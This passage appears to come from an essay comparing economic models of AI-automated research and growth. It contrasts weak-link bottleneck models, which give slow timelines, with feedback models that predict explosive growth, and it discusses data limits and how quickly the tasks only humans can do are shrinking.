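In one of the simulation's input ranges, research input has grown by about 1.15 a year if it includes computing power for experiments as well as staff, compared with 0.86 for staff alone. Including computing power lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. This adjustment could be too large or too small, because Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how easily researchers can replace computing power conflict.

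Another omission makes the model's estimates of AI progress too low. If an AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would count it only as more efficient at that task, although better choices might improve the whole project. The model also doesn't cover full automation. If AI took over the last human task, the ceiling would disappear, and the outcome would depend on efficiency and on the inputs that the model leaves out.

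The data are also limited because they describe a time when people did nearly all the research. The growth rate for staff mostly covers the period since late 2022, and the main figure for efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025. The doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress that METR measured came later, but it doesn't test the model either, because the company's staff and computing power weren't fixed.

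### Weak links in the wider economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti also divide work into tasks that can't easily replace one another, but they model the whole economy. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers on individual tasks. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. It accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

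The tasks that remain are the weak links. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so in this model even an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. In research, for example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which one to invert (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

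Jones and Tonetti find a long timescale. Their results include output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In the fastest scenario they consider, every automated task improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by then.

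Davidson and three other economists now reach a very different result from a model that also has bottlenecks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes two kinds of feedback, in which advances in one field of research help others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

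Timelines of six years and more than seventy are hard to reconcile, but the models have more in common than that gap suggests. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) points out, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues get their explosion despite the bottlenecks only if automation advances fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's model, weak links delay growth for as long as people keep doing those tasks. The models differ largely in how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, which is also what Tadepalli's capability returns measure.

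There is some evidence that the share of AI research work that only people can do is shrinking quickly. Tadepalli's baseline figures imply that better software alone cuts it by about 69% a year. If that pace held, the share would fall to about a thirtieth of its present size in three years. The 69% figure comes from well-specified tasks, so it is probably too high for research as a whole. No comparable measurement exists for nursing, construction or the other work that makes up most of the economy.

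AI could also become dangerous while economic growth is still slow. Jones notes that the weak links that delay AI's benefits can make harm easier, because breaking one link can disable the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before it had much effect on economic output.

A forecaster could accept Jones and Tonetti's timescale for the economy and still expect AI software to improve much sooner. The two forecasts would conflict only if better software soon required more chips, electricity and data centres, because the slower parts of the economy supply those.
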